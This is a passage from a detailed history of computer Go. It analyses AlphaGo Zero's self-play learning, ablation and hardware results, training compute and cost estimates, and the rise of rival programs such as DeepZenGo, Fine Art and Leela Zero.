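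In the third term, θ is the set of all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and the constant c is 0.0001. The term adds a small penalty for large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The last column of the table shows how training changes the policy. With softmax probabilities, the second term changes each move's score in proportion to π − p, so B's score rises and A's and C's fall. The first term lowers v. One update changes very little, but suppose that after many batches the probabilities are 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09 and the value is 0. The first two terms then add up to 1.00 + 0.92 = 1.92, down from 2.30. The next search of a similar position therefore starts from better move probabilities, as it did in Master's training.

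Move B became more likely even though Black lost the game. Under the 2015 self-play rule, the loss would have made all of Black's moves less likely. AlphaGo Zero's policy has a separate target for each position, and the result of the game affects only the value.

### Why a search can teach a network

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as "its own teacher". It can teach itself because its search uses information that the network's first answer lacks. The network evaluates a position in one pass, while the search combines up to 1,600 such evaluations of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Even at the end of training, the search still produced much better moves than the network alone, which had a rating of 3,055 compared with 5,185 for the full program.

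At first the network's judgments are random, and a search based on them is not much better. But the rules determine exactly who won a finished game, so the network can probably first learn to judge positions near the end, which makes searches from slightly earlier positions more reliable, and so on back towards the opening.

In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *AlphaZero and Self Play*, Silver described self-play as a way to correct errors. AlphaGo had persistently misjudged certain positions, errors that he called delusions. If a program evaluates such a position as winning and then loses, the loss reveals an error. Silver acknowledged that fixing one error can create another, but he argued that a program that could store every position in a table would still progress towards perfect play. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many for any real program to store. The argument therefore makes the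 success of self-play less surprising but does not guarantee it for a neural network.

Better evidence comes from a second team that invented much the same loop. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it Expert Iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. They used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, on a 9-by-9 board, and tested the steps separately:

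- **The network can catch up with the search.** They trained a network to imitate a plain Monte Carlo search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without searching at all, the network then won 87 of 162 games against that search.
- **The network improves the search.** When the network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.
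- **The full set of probabilities is a better target than the chosen move.** A network trained on the share of simulations for every move was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the search's final choice, although both predicted that choice about equally often. The shares also tell the network when a second move was nearly as good.

Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with the reinforcement learning rule that AlphaGo had used in 2015, starting both from the same network. Expert Iteration learned faster and reached stronger play, with little variation between runs. They attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so makes the network less likely to learn a trick that works only against its current opponent. This explanation fits AlphaGo Zero's results. Its strength rose smoothly, although many researchers had expected learning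 from self-play to cycle through the same strategies or forget earlier lessons.

Anthony and colleagues worked on small-board Hex, which is much easier than Go, and AlphaGo Zero's training used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. The two projects were independent. Anthony and colleagues published their first version, which had only a policy network, in May 2017, after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was public. They developed their value network before that paper came out but published it afterwards.

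### Dropping the rollouts

AlphaGo Zero evaluates a position using only the network's value estimate. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program instead scores the final position by the rules.

Dropping rollouts probably worked mainly because the network's value estimates had become much more accurate. The network learned from games in which a search chose every move, and those games improved as the program did. Rollouts still depended on a fast but weak policy, so averaging their results with a good estimate could easily make it worse.

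The one advantage of rollouts was that their errors differed from the network's. Without them, only a deeper search could correct the network when it misjudged a position. But removing them also removed the rollout policy's hand-designed patterns, which contained much of the Go knowledge left in the program.

### What was still built in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero. It had the rules, including which moves are legal, and used them to simulate moves during its search and to score finished games. Its input and output matched the grid of the board. It also used the board's symmetry, training on all eight equivalent versions of each position produced by rotation and reflection, and rotating or reflecting positions at random before evaluating them during a search.

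Human players usually stop when they agree which groups are dead, but a program that starts with random play has no way to agree on this. AlphaGo Zero's training games therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which treats every stone still on the board as alive. Each side counts its stones and the empty areas that only its stones border, so a player has to capture a group to get credit for killing it.

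AlphaGo Zero did not even have the usual ban on filling one's own eyes. Training games simply ended after 722 moves at the latest.

The title's claim of learning "without human knowledge" is fair with respect to Go strategy, but people still made many decisions about the learning process. For example, they chose the network design and added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program would sometimes try moves it had rated low. They also tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary training run.

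### Three days, then forty

The first full run used the smaller network and lasted about three days, during which the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had a higher rating than the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the time limits of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, while its opponent used 48 TPUs across many machines. By the one-in-twenty standard applied earlier to the human matches, 100 straight wins imply a true win rate of at least 97%.

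During training, AlphaGo Zero learned Go in partly the same order as people do. At three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups could live. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them for variations of its own. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though people learn them almost at once. This may be because the benefit of a ladder appears only after a long series of forced moves, and 1,600 simulations rarely follow one line that far unless the network already gives its moves a high probability.

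A second run, also starting from random weights but using the larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, again with two hours per player. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives AlphaGo Zero an expected win rate of 87%.

Master used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but differed in its starting point, input planes and rollouts. Any of these differences could account for some of AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 margin, so the result does not show that human games had held Master back.

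### Was human data a handicap?

For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller network for three days to predict moves in KGS games. They compared it with the copy that had learned from self-play, using the same search for both. The table shows how well each network predicted professional games, which neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
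|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games played better at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. The self-play version was less accurate at predicting human moves, so Silver and colleagues conclude that it may have learned a different kind of strategy from the kind people use.

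The second row shows that the self-play network predicted winners better than the human-trained one, though neither did very well, since always calling the game even would give an error of 0.25. The text of the accepted manuscript reverses this result and credits the human-trained network with the better predictions. If the table is right, self-play produced a network that was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win.

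The comparison is somewhat unfair to human games. To stop the network from memorising results, the team gave the value term only a hundredth of its normal weight when training on them. This worked, as the error was almost the same on new KGS games (0.185) as on the training games (0.177). AlphaGo's earlier attempt to learn values from human games had an error twice as large on new games. So human games were a better source of values than the 2015 result had suggested, though still worse than self-play.

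The human-trained network never went on to learn from self-play, so the experiment shows only that imitation alone reaches a lower level than self-play alone. It didn't test whether a program that started with imitation and continued with self-play would do worse than one that used only self-play. The human-trained network's early lead suggests that starting with imitation would at least save time.

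AlphaGo Zero also needed far more experience than a person does. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that about five million games is "vastly more" than Lee had played to become a champion. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, one forty-fifth of the games in the three-day run.

### AlphaZero drops the Go-specific parts

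In December 2017 Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a version of the same method that could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They made four main changes:

1. The value became the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn.
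2. The program stopped using rotations and reflections, since chess and shogi do not have Go's symmetry.
3. The latest network always played the training games. It no longer had to beat the previous best one first.
4. All three games used nearly the same settings, with no separate tuning of the search for each.

AlphaZero still had to be trained separately for each game, starting from random weights. In the final evaluation, published in *Science* in December 2018, it beat the leading chess program Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. It also won 91% of its games against the leading shogi program Elmo.

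Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The preprint had reported 60 wins in 100 faster games. A 61% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 78 Elo points, which is small compared with the gaps between versions of AlphaGo.

DeepMind's announcement *AlphaZero* describes AlphaGo Zero as "the strongest Go player known", but AlphaZero played only the smaller version from the three-day run. It did not play the 40-day version that beat Master, so this result does not show that AlphaZero was the strongest of DeepMind's Go programs.

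*Learning to Play* calls it interesting that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the board's symmetry. The result shows that a program can do without this knowledge, but it probably needs more training data to do so. AlphaZero trained on the same number of batches as AlphaGo Zero, but each batch was twice as large. In the preprint's run, it also played 21 million games, more than four times as many as AlphaGo Zero had in three days. AlphaGo Zero could make up for much of that difference by using symmetry to turn each position into eight.

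### Hours of training and years of research

The most quoted figures from these papers are times, such as 36 hours to pass the version that beat Lee. They depend heavily on the hardware and on how a team uses it, as AlphaZero's two published Go runs show:

| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pass the version that beat Lee | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Training batches by then | 165,000 | 74,000 |
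| Length of the whole run | 34 hours | 13 days |

The later run took almost four times as long to reach the same level but needed fewer than half as many batches. Both runs used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games. The later run processed batches at about a ninth of the speed, so the TPUs had about nine times as long to play games for each batch. The times of 8 and 30 hours therefore depend on how each run was set up as well as on the algorithm.

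The times are also short because so many games ran at once. At about 200 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, playing AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 12 years.

The curves also leave out the work of finding a method that learns so smoothly. Learning Go from self-play was an old idea. NeuroGo had tried it in the 1990s and RLGO later, but both still played at a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero combined self-play with a tree search that dated from 2006, a selection formula from the first AlphaGo and a network design from image recognition. Silver and colleagues describe the repeated retraining of the value network before the Seoul match as "an initial step" towards the new algorithm.

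Silver said in the interview that he thought of the algorithm on his honeymoon, before the match with Lee in March 2016. The team was too busy preparing for that match to try it, and the paper reached *Nature* more than a year later. Before they ran the experiment, he gave self-play alone about a 50% chance of matching the existing program.

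## How much strength came from hardware, networks and search

DeepMind changed AlphaGo's networks, training data, search and chips between 2015 and 2017, often several at once, so match results alone cannot show which change mattered most. Both AlphaGo papers in *Nature* report ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component and measure the effect on strength.

### Taking the 2015 program apart

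For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo, most of them missing one or more parts. Each had five seconds per move on a machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and up to 8 graphics processors (GPUs). Versions that searched without the policy network got their move probabilities from a simpler policy based on small patterns. The table gives their Elo ratings.

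| How the program judged positions | With the policy network | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| Not at all (no search) | 1,517 | – |

In the same tournament, Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 and Zen 1,888.

Without either network, AlphaGo was an ordinary Monte Carlo program, and not a very good one. It was rated 472 points lower than Crazy Stone, although it ran on 48 CPUs and Crazy Stone on 32. Its rollouts used less Go knowledge than those of the best rival programs. Tree search and the hardware of a single machine therefore don't explain AlphaGo's strength on their own.

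Adding the policy network to this stripped-down version gained 959 points, and then adding the value network gained another 474. When the value network was added first, it gained 620 points, and the policy network then gained 813. The policy network contributed more in either order, but each network added less when the other was already there.

Rating points can be converted into handicap stones. Crazy Stone's rating rose by 597 points when it received four stones. White kept its komi in those games, so the handicap amounted to three free moves, or about 200 points each. By that measure, the value network was worth two or three stones.

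Even without a value network, AlphaGo was 487 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. This is surprising because Darkforest also combined a policy network with rollouts but only matched Crazy Stone. Darkforest's borrowed rollout rules and narrower search may explain some of the difference. If so, the benefit of a policy network depends a good deal on the rest of the program.

Although later versions dropped rollouts, removing them from the complete program lowered its rating by 713 points, compared with 474 for removing the value network. Silver and colleagues thought the two methods complemented each other, because the value network estimated the results of games between strong players and the rollouts gave exact scores for games between weak ones. The value network's main advantage was efficiency, since a single evaluation was almost as accurate as a set of rollouts played by the self-play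 policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

Smaller gaps in the table deserve some caution. The version with a value network and rollouts but no policy network is rated 560 points above the policy network playing alone, which implies it should win 96% of their games. It won 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 67%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* found the same failure of transitivity in other pairings from this tournament. The complete program's lead is much more reliable, since it won at least 95% of its games against every other version.

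### Accuracy costs time

A better but slower network can make a program weaker. Silver and colleagues tested this with a policy network that had 256 filters per layer. To make its predictions more accurate, they averaged its output over several rotations and reflections of the same position.

| Orientations averaged | Human moves predicted | Time per evaluation | Network alone: wins against the match network | Complete program: wins against the match version |
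|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Averaging predictions over different orientations of the board helped the network slightly when it played alone. It greatly weakened the complete program, because the search received move probabilities for far fewer positions. The often quoted accuracy of 57.0% therefore comes from a network that DeepMind never used in a match. The match version had 192 filters, processed one orientation at a time and predicted 55.4% of moves.

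### From one graphics processor to 280

Silver and colleagues also ran the complete program on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 |

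The second GPU added 557 points, probably because 40 search threads were sending positions to a single chip faster than it could evaluate them. The next two doublings added 112 and 40. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, about five doublings, added 278 points, or about 54 per doubling.

AlphaGo needed little hardware to beat its rivals. With one search thread and 8 GPUs, it was rated 2,203, well above Crazy Stone. One thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second, which gave it time for roughly 2,000 per move. Pachi, which ran 400,000 simulations per move in the main tournament, was rated 1,298.

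The row with 176 GPUs describes the cluster that played Fan Hui. Silver and colleagues confirm that number in their 2017 paper, so the figure of 48 GPUs listed at computer-go.info is wrong.

The cluster probably made a real difference to that match. Fan Hui's rating on the scale in these tables was 2,908, almost the same as AlphaGo's on a single machine. The cluster's extra 250 points raised AlphaGo's expected win rate from about half to about four games in five.

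### What a faster computer was worth before AlphaGo

Grace's figure of about 100 Elo points per doubling of computing power, and less for stronger programs, came from two experiments. In one, Baudiš and Gailly varied the number of rollouts that Pachi played per move. In the other, from 2008, testers compared MoGo with a weaker program called FatMan. They started MoGo at 64 rollouts and FatMan at 1,024 to make them about equally strong, then repeatedly doubled both numbers.

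In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. A sixfold speedup, or about 2.6 doublings, would therefore have added about 260 Elo points there. Pachi gained more from a single large machine than from clusters, whose machines could not share memory quickly.

AlphaGo followed much the same pattern. With 8 GPUs, five successive doublings of the number of search threads, from 1 to 32, added 190, 171, 101, 113 and 89 points. Moving from the single machine to a cluster with eight times as many GPUs added only 47 points, although the cluster also used fewer search threads.

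Grace estimated that hardware had accounted for about half the progress in computer Go over the previous three decades. Was its share larger or smaller for AlphaGo?

### Splitting the gain from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo

On the cluster that played Fan Hui, AlphaGo was rated 3,140, which is 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. One way to divide this gain is to change the program first and the hardware second. AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU, the closest match to Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs, was rated 2,181, so changing the program added 252 points. Moving AlphaGo to the cluster added the other 959.

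The alternative is to change the hardware first. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have gained about 520 points, which is a generous estimate because returns diminish and clusters are inefficient. Replacing Crazy Stone with AlphaGo would then account for at least 690 points.

| Order of changes | Gain from the program | Gain from the hardware | Hardware's share |
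|---|---|---|---|
| Program first | 252 | 959 | 79% |
| Hardware first | At least 690 | At most 520 | At most 43% |

Hardware's share depends so much on the order because GPUs helped AlphaGo enormously but would have done almost nothing for Crazy Stone, which had no large neural networks to run on them. AlphaGo's second GPU accounts for more than half of the 959 points in the first row. Counting the single machine's 8 GPUs as part of the program gives a third answer, with 961 points from the program and 250 from the cluster. No single percentage is correct, because the networks and the chips were worth far more together than separately.

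The second row is also partly guesswork, because nobody tested Crazy Stone on AlphaGo's cluster. Silver and colleagues gave each rival program the best hardware it supported, which was 32 CPUs for Crazy Stone and only 8 for Zen. Neither program could have used the cluster without new code. The closest test is AlphaGo without its networks, which was rated only 1,457 on 48 CPUs, but its rollouts were weaker than Crazy Stone's.

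Other useful experiments are missing. DeepMind did not report how Crazy Stone or Zen would have played with AlphaGo's policy network. It also published no tests of the Seoul version or Master on different amounts of hardware, and no test of AlphaGo Zero's learning method with the computing budget of 2015.

### What the new network design added

Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on the networks themselves in their 2017 paper. They trained networks of four designs on the same data, the last two million self-play games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, and gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search and five seconds per move. Two designs used ordinary convolutional layers, as in the Seoul version, and two used residual layers. In each pair, one design had separate policy and value networks and the other combined them into one network with two outputs.

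Switching to residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these design changes alone added roughly as much strength as the gap between Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

But the 600 points for residual layers also include the effect of a deeper network, since the residual networks had 39 layers before the output branches and the ordinary ones had 12.

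A merged network also evaluates a position for both purposes in one pass, so a search can examine about twice as many positions in the same time. Judging by the earlier gains from hardware, that would account for only about 100 of the 600 points. Silver and colleagues also considered speed less important. They thought the main benefit came from training the same layers for two tasks, which pushes a network towards features useful for both. The merged network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting who would win.

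All four networks learned from games that a merged residual network had already played. The older design might have fallen further behind if it had played its own training games, since its weaker play would have produced worse data. The experiment measured how well each design learned from good data, which is only one part of AlphaGo Zero's training loop.

### Stronger play on fewer chips

The ratings below come from the 2017 paper, which took Crazy Stone's rating from the 2016 tournament. The AlphaGo versions had five seconds per move.

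| Program | Elo | Hardware used to play |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 32 CPUs |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | One evaluation per move |

The fall from 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs is hard to interpret because the two kinds of chip differ in speed. The step from the Seoul version to Master is easier, since Master used a tenth of the computing power. On AlphaGo's 2015 cluster, doubling the computing power added a little over 50 Elo points, so a cut of this size should have lowered the rating by nearly 200. Master gained 1,119 points instead, so better networks and training must have added around 1,300.

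The exact ratings are not certain. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating them, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo were unrealistically high. A graph in DeepMind's public announcement (2017) shows the Seoul version at about 3,500 and Master at about 4,750, both somewhat lower than in the paper. Neither problem is large enough to change the order of the versions.

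AlphaGo Zero still depended on search, as the last row shows, because its network alone was 2,130 points weaker than the full program. In 2015, the gap between the policy network alone and the complete program on a single machine was 1,373 points. The network had since improved by about 1,500 points, and search added more strength than before, perhaps because it multiplies the benefit of good judgment by applying it to thousands of later positions.

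The network alone was only 89 Elo points weaker than the October 2015 version, which ran on 176 GPUs. By the Elo formula, the network would win about 37% of games against that version while examining one position per move.

### Computation moves from playing to training

DeepMind trained the 2015 networks on 50 GPUs, less than a third as many as it used to play Fan Hui.

By 2017 the balance had reversed, and training used far more hardware than play. AlphaGo Zero played its matches on 4 TPUs, but its three-day training run included more than 12 years' worth of games, so about 1,500 games had to be running at any one time. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* assumes slightly longer games and estimates about 2,000 TPUs, which it says Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed. For AlphaZero, the research institute Epoch AI lists 5,064 processors.

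Estimates of the total training computation differ widely. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The middle column below comes from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models.

| Program | Training FLOP, Epoch AI's list | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | – |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | – |
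| Master | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | Over 10²³ |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| AlphaZero | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | – |

The higher estimate for Master comes from another Epoch AI analysis, which counts Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first AI models above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times any predecessor. The one for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, comes from Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in total.

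The two figures for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 250, and a rough calculation suggests why. Each layer of the network applies 256 filters of size 3 by 3 by 256 at 361 points, and each weight involves one multiplication and one addition. One evaluation with 79 layers therefore takes

2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 79 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Training on a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods. The 40-day run used 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Multiplying the number of positions by the computation needed to train on each gives 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost exactly the figure on Epoch AI's list. That figure evidently includes only the computation used to adjust the network's weights.

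The program also had to play the games it learned from. At 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, 29 million games require about 9 × 10¹² evaluations, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 500 times as much computation as adjusting the weights. This estimate is probably somewhat too high because the program reused parts of its search from one move to the next, so Carey's figure of about half as much is plausible.

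On Epoch AI's list, the Seoul version appears to have used more training computation than any other version of AlphaGo. That ranking is misleading if the later entries leave out the self-play games. Epoch AI's guide also gives its estimates wide 90% ranges, which extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction, depending on the level of confidence.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's training computation was search. DeepMind moved searching from the match to the months before it by training the network on the results.

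Most published cost estimates are for AlphaGo Zero. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that repeating the AlphaGo Zero paper's experiments would cost $35 million in computing power. It assumes that each training game ran on a machine with 4 TPUs, as AlphaGo Zero's matches did. If the three-day run used only about 2,000 TPUs in total, this assumption makes the estimate several times too high.

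Carey thought Google's own costs were perhaps a tenth of what it charged the public, which would reduce the cost of the final run from $35 million to about $3 million. Carey settled on about $10 million after including earlier experiments. Demis Hassabis also gave a figure of up to $35 million, but that was the price of the hardware, which DeepMind also used for other projects. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the true cost of a training run may be several times higher or lower than such estimates. AlphaGo Zero's final run probably cost millions of dollars, but a more precise figure would be hard to justify.

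### How far training can replace search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* measured how much extra training could replace search in Hex, on boards of up to 9 by 9. Its author used AlphaZero's method to train many programs of different sizes, then gave them different amounts of search. With ten times as much training computation, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth as much computation during games, down to a minimum of a single evaluation per search.

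AlphaGo allows a rough check of the Hex exchange rate on a full-sized Go board. The October 2015 version, running on 176 GPUs, could evaluate about 200,000 positions in five seconds. AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong with a single evaluation, which took about 12 times as much computation as one of the earlier version's. Playing computation fell by a factor of roughly 15,000, while training computation, including self-play games, rose by a factor of about 800. At the Hex exchange rate, that much extra training should have cut playing computation by a factor of about 2,600.

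The real saving was at least six times as large as predicted. Improvements in network design could easily explain the difference, since the Hex programs all used the same method. Both results still indicate that extra training can replace a very large amount of search.

Search still adds strength to much more heavily trained programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) studied KataGo, an open-source program that learns in a similar way to AlphaZero. KataGo's strongest network at the time had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, a GPU from 2017. The paper estimates that without search this network played like one of the top 100 players in Europe, although elsewhere it describes the network as competitive with top professionals. With 4,096 simulations per move, the paper judges it much stronger than any human.

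A program can also learn without search, but this seems to be less efficient. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero from random play through self-play, with no search in training. After five months on 7 GPUs, or about 1,060 GPU-days, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. KataGo's first major run took 513 GPU-days and produced a program that beat Leela Zero. The GPUs may have differed between the two projects, so the comparison is loose, but QZero took about twice as many GPU-days to reach what was probably a lower level.

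## Other teams reach superhuman strength, 2016 to 2020

Zen, one of the programs that AlphaGo beat easily in DeepMind's 2015 tests, won an even game against a top professional in November 2016. By March 2017 Fine Art, a new program from the Chinese internet company Tencent, was stronger than Zen. Both reached that level before DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017. Several teams then copied AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop and made their code public. In 2019 one of these programs, KataGo, became stronger than Facebook's copy with about a fiftieth of the computation.

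### DeepZenGo

On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended, Zen received three handicap stones from the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi and won. Facebook's Darkforest lost to him at the same handicap, according to computer-go.info. That summer, Zen received two stones and beat three professionals but lost twice to a fourth, Chun-Hsun Chou. The second loss came in August, when Zen was running without a graphics processor or its new value network.

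A newer version reached 9 dan on KGS in September, and Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, arranged a match between the program, now called DeepZenGo, and Cho Chikun. The association's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016) lists three even games on 19, 20 and 23 November, with a komi of 6½ points and two hours per player plus overtime.

Cho won 2–1. In *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1*, Lisy (2016) reports that Zen led for most of the first game but lost after a mistake in the endgame. It won the second by killing one of Cho's groups. In the third it fell behind early and never caught up. Many people had considered Cho the world's best player in the 1980s, and Lisy thought he still played at a top professional level.

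DeepZenGo won a game against Cho without a handicap, only 20 months after he had beaten Crazy Stone while giving it three stones. DeepZenGo ran on one machine with 44 processor cores and four GPUs. AlphaGo had used 176 GPUs against Fan Hui, though of an older type.

Three games are too few to measure the program's strength precisely, but later results are consistent with them. At the World Go Championship in March 2017, with three hours per player, DeepZenGo won one of its three games against leading professionals from China, South Korea and Japan. The list at computer-go.info includes twelve even games between Zen and professionals from November 2016 to July 2017, including those with Cho, and Zen won seven. These results put Zen at professional strength, but not clearly above the best humans.

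Other programs were improving just as fast. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* came from the same Taiwanese team as the program CGI. In July 2016 CGI lost to Chou with a two-stone handicap. A year later it beat him 2–0 in even games.

### Fine Art

Tencent's vice-president Yao Xing first asked Liu Yongsheng, an engineer at the company, about building a Go program on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Liu knew little about the subject and asked for time to read. Synced (2017) interviewed him after the program's first tournament and gave this timeline:

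| Date | Fine Art's progress |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demonstration version, about 5 kyu |
| End of June | Stronger than amateur 6 dan |
| 23 August | First online win against a professional |
| 2 November | Beats the world champion Jiang Weijie |
| 19 November | Wins one game against Ke Jie and loses one |
| 28 November | Beats Park Junghwan 5–1 |
| From 14 February 2017 | Wins about 90% of games against national and world champions |

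Thirteen people worked on Fine Art. Liu said its design more or less followed the January 2016 AlphaGo paper, with a policy network, a value network and a tree search. The team added its own ways of producing better self-play games, which he credited for a more accurate value network. He also thought Fine Art was unusually good at capturing races, a weakness of many programs. Professionals helped the team find errors that its members were too weak at Go to see.

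Fine Art entered the UEC Cup, an annual computer tournament in Tokyo, on 18 and 19 March 2017. *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (Yang, 2017) reports 30 entrants. Fine Art won all eleven of its games and beat DeepZenGo in the final. Liu thought the two programs were level for the first 100 moves of their games, but Hideki Kato of the Zen team wrote that Zen had four GPUs and was "easily beaten", in a message quoted by Uberdude in *Games from 10th UEC Cup*.

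Tencent gave no figures for Fine Art's hardware. Liu said only that the multi-machine version used fewer resources than DeepMind had reported for AlphaGo, and that a single-machine version was not much weaker.

A week later both finalists beat Ryo Ichiriki, a 7-dan professional, in even games. In the event's four earlier editions, the programs had taken three or four handicap stones and won only half their games (Power, 2017, *The Power Report*).

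By spring 2017 Fine Art was probably stronger than the best humans, at least online, since its 90% win rate against champions implies a lead of about 380 Elo points over them. By 9 March it had won 406 of 534 online games, or 76%. In another article, Power took a similar figure to mean that Fine Art was not quite as strong as Master, but the total includes games by earlier, weaker versions. Master had completed its 60 straight wins only six weeks before Fine Art's 90% run began.

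After Tencent upgraded Fine Art on 10 January 2018, the program won 30 of 34 games in which it gave professionals a two-stone handicap, according to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*. It beat Ke Jie at that handicap on 17 January in only 77 moves. The AlphaGo Zero paper had come out three months earlier, so the upgrade may have used DeepMind's newer methods.

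The handicap may also have been smaller than it sounds. In November 2018 the professional Li Qincheng took two stones from Fine Art and won. A contributor to the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) believed that Black still gave White 7½ points of komi. If so, the handicap was worth one stone instead of one and a half.

### Leela Zero and Minigo

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method but not its code or trained network. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had earlier written a Monte Carlo program called Leela, started an open-source copy. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the copy's public repository to 24 October 2017, six days after DeepMind's announcement.

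According to the description that accompanies Leela Zero, the program is "a fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero, but recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take an estimated 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. A thousand ordinary computers running day and night would still need 1.7 years. Pascutto therefore asked volunteers to run the program on their own computers, which played the training games and sent them to a central server.

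To save computation, Leela Zero began with small networks and moved to larger ones as progress slowed. Bugs held back the first 10% to 15% of its training. Even so, by April 2018 it was the strongest open-source Go program, and *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) described it as superhuman the following February. The date it passed the best humans is unclear, because it improved gradually and played no formal match against them.

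Tian and colleagues put three other open programs, Minigo, AQ, and PhoenixGo, at a similar level. Minigo's developers built it with Google's TensorFlow software. PhoenixGo came from Tencent, which also released a trained network for it, according to *Learning to Play*.

### ELF OpenGo

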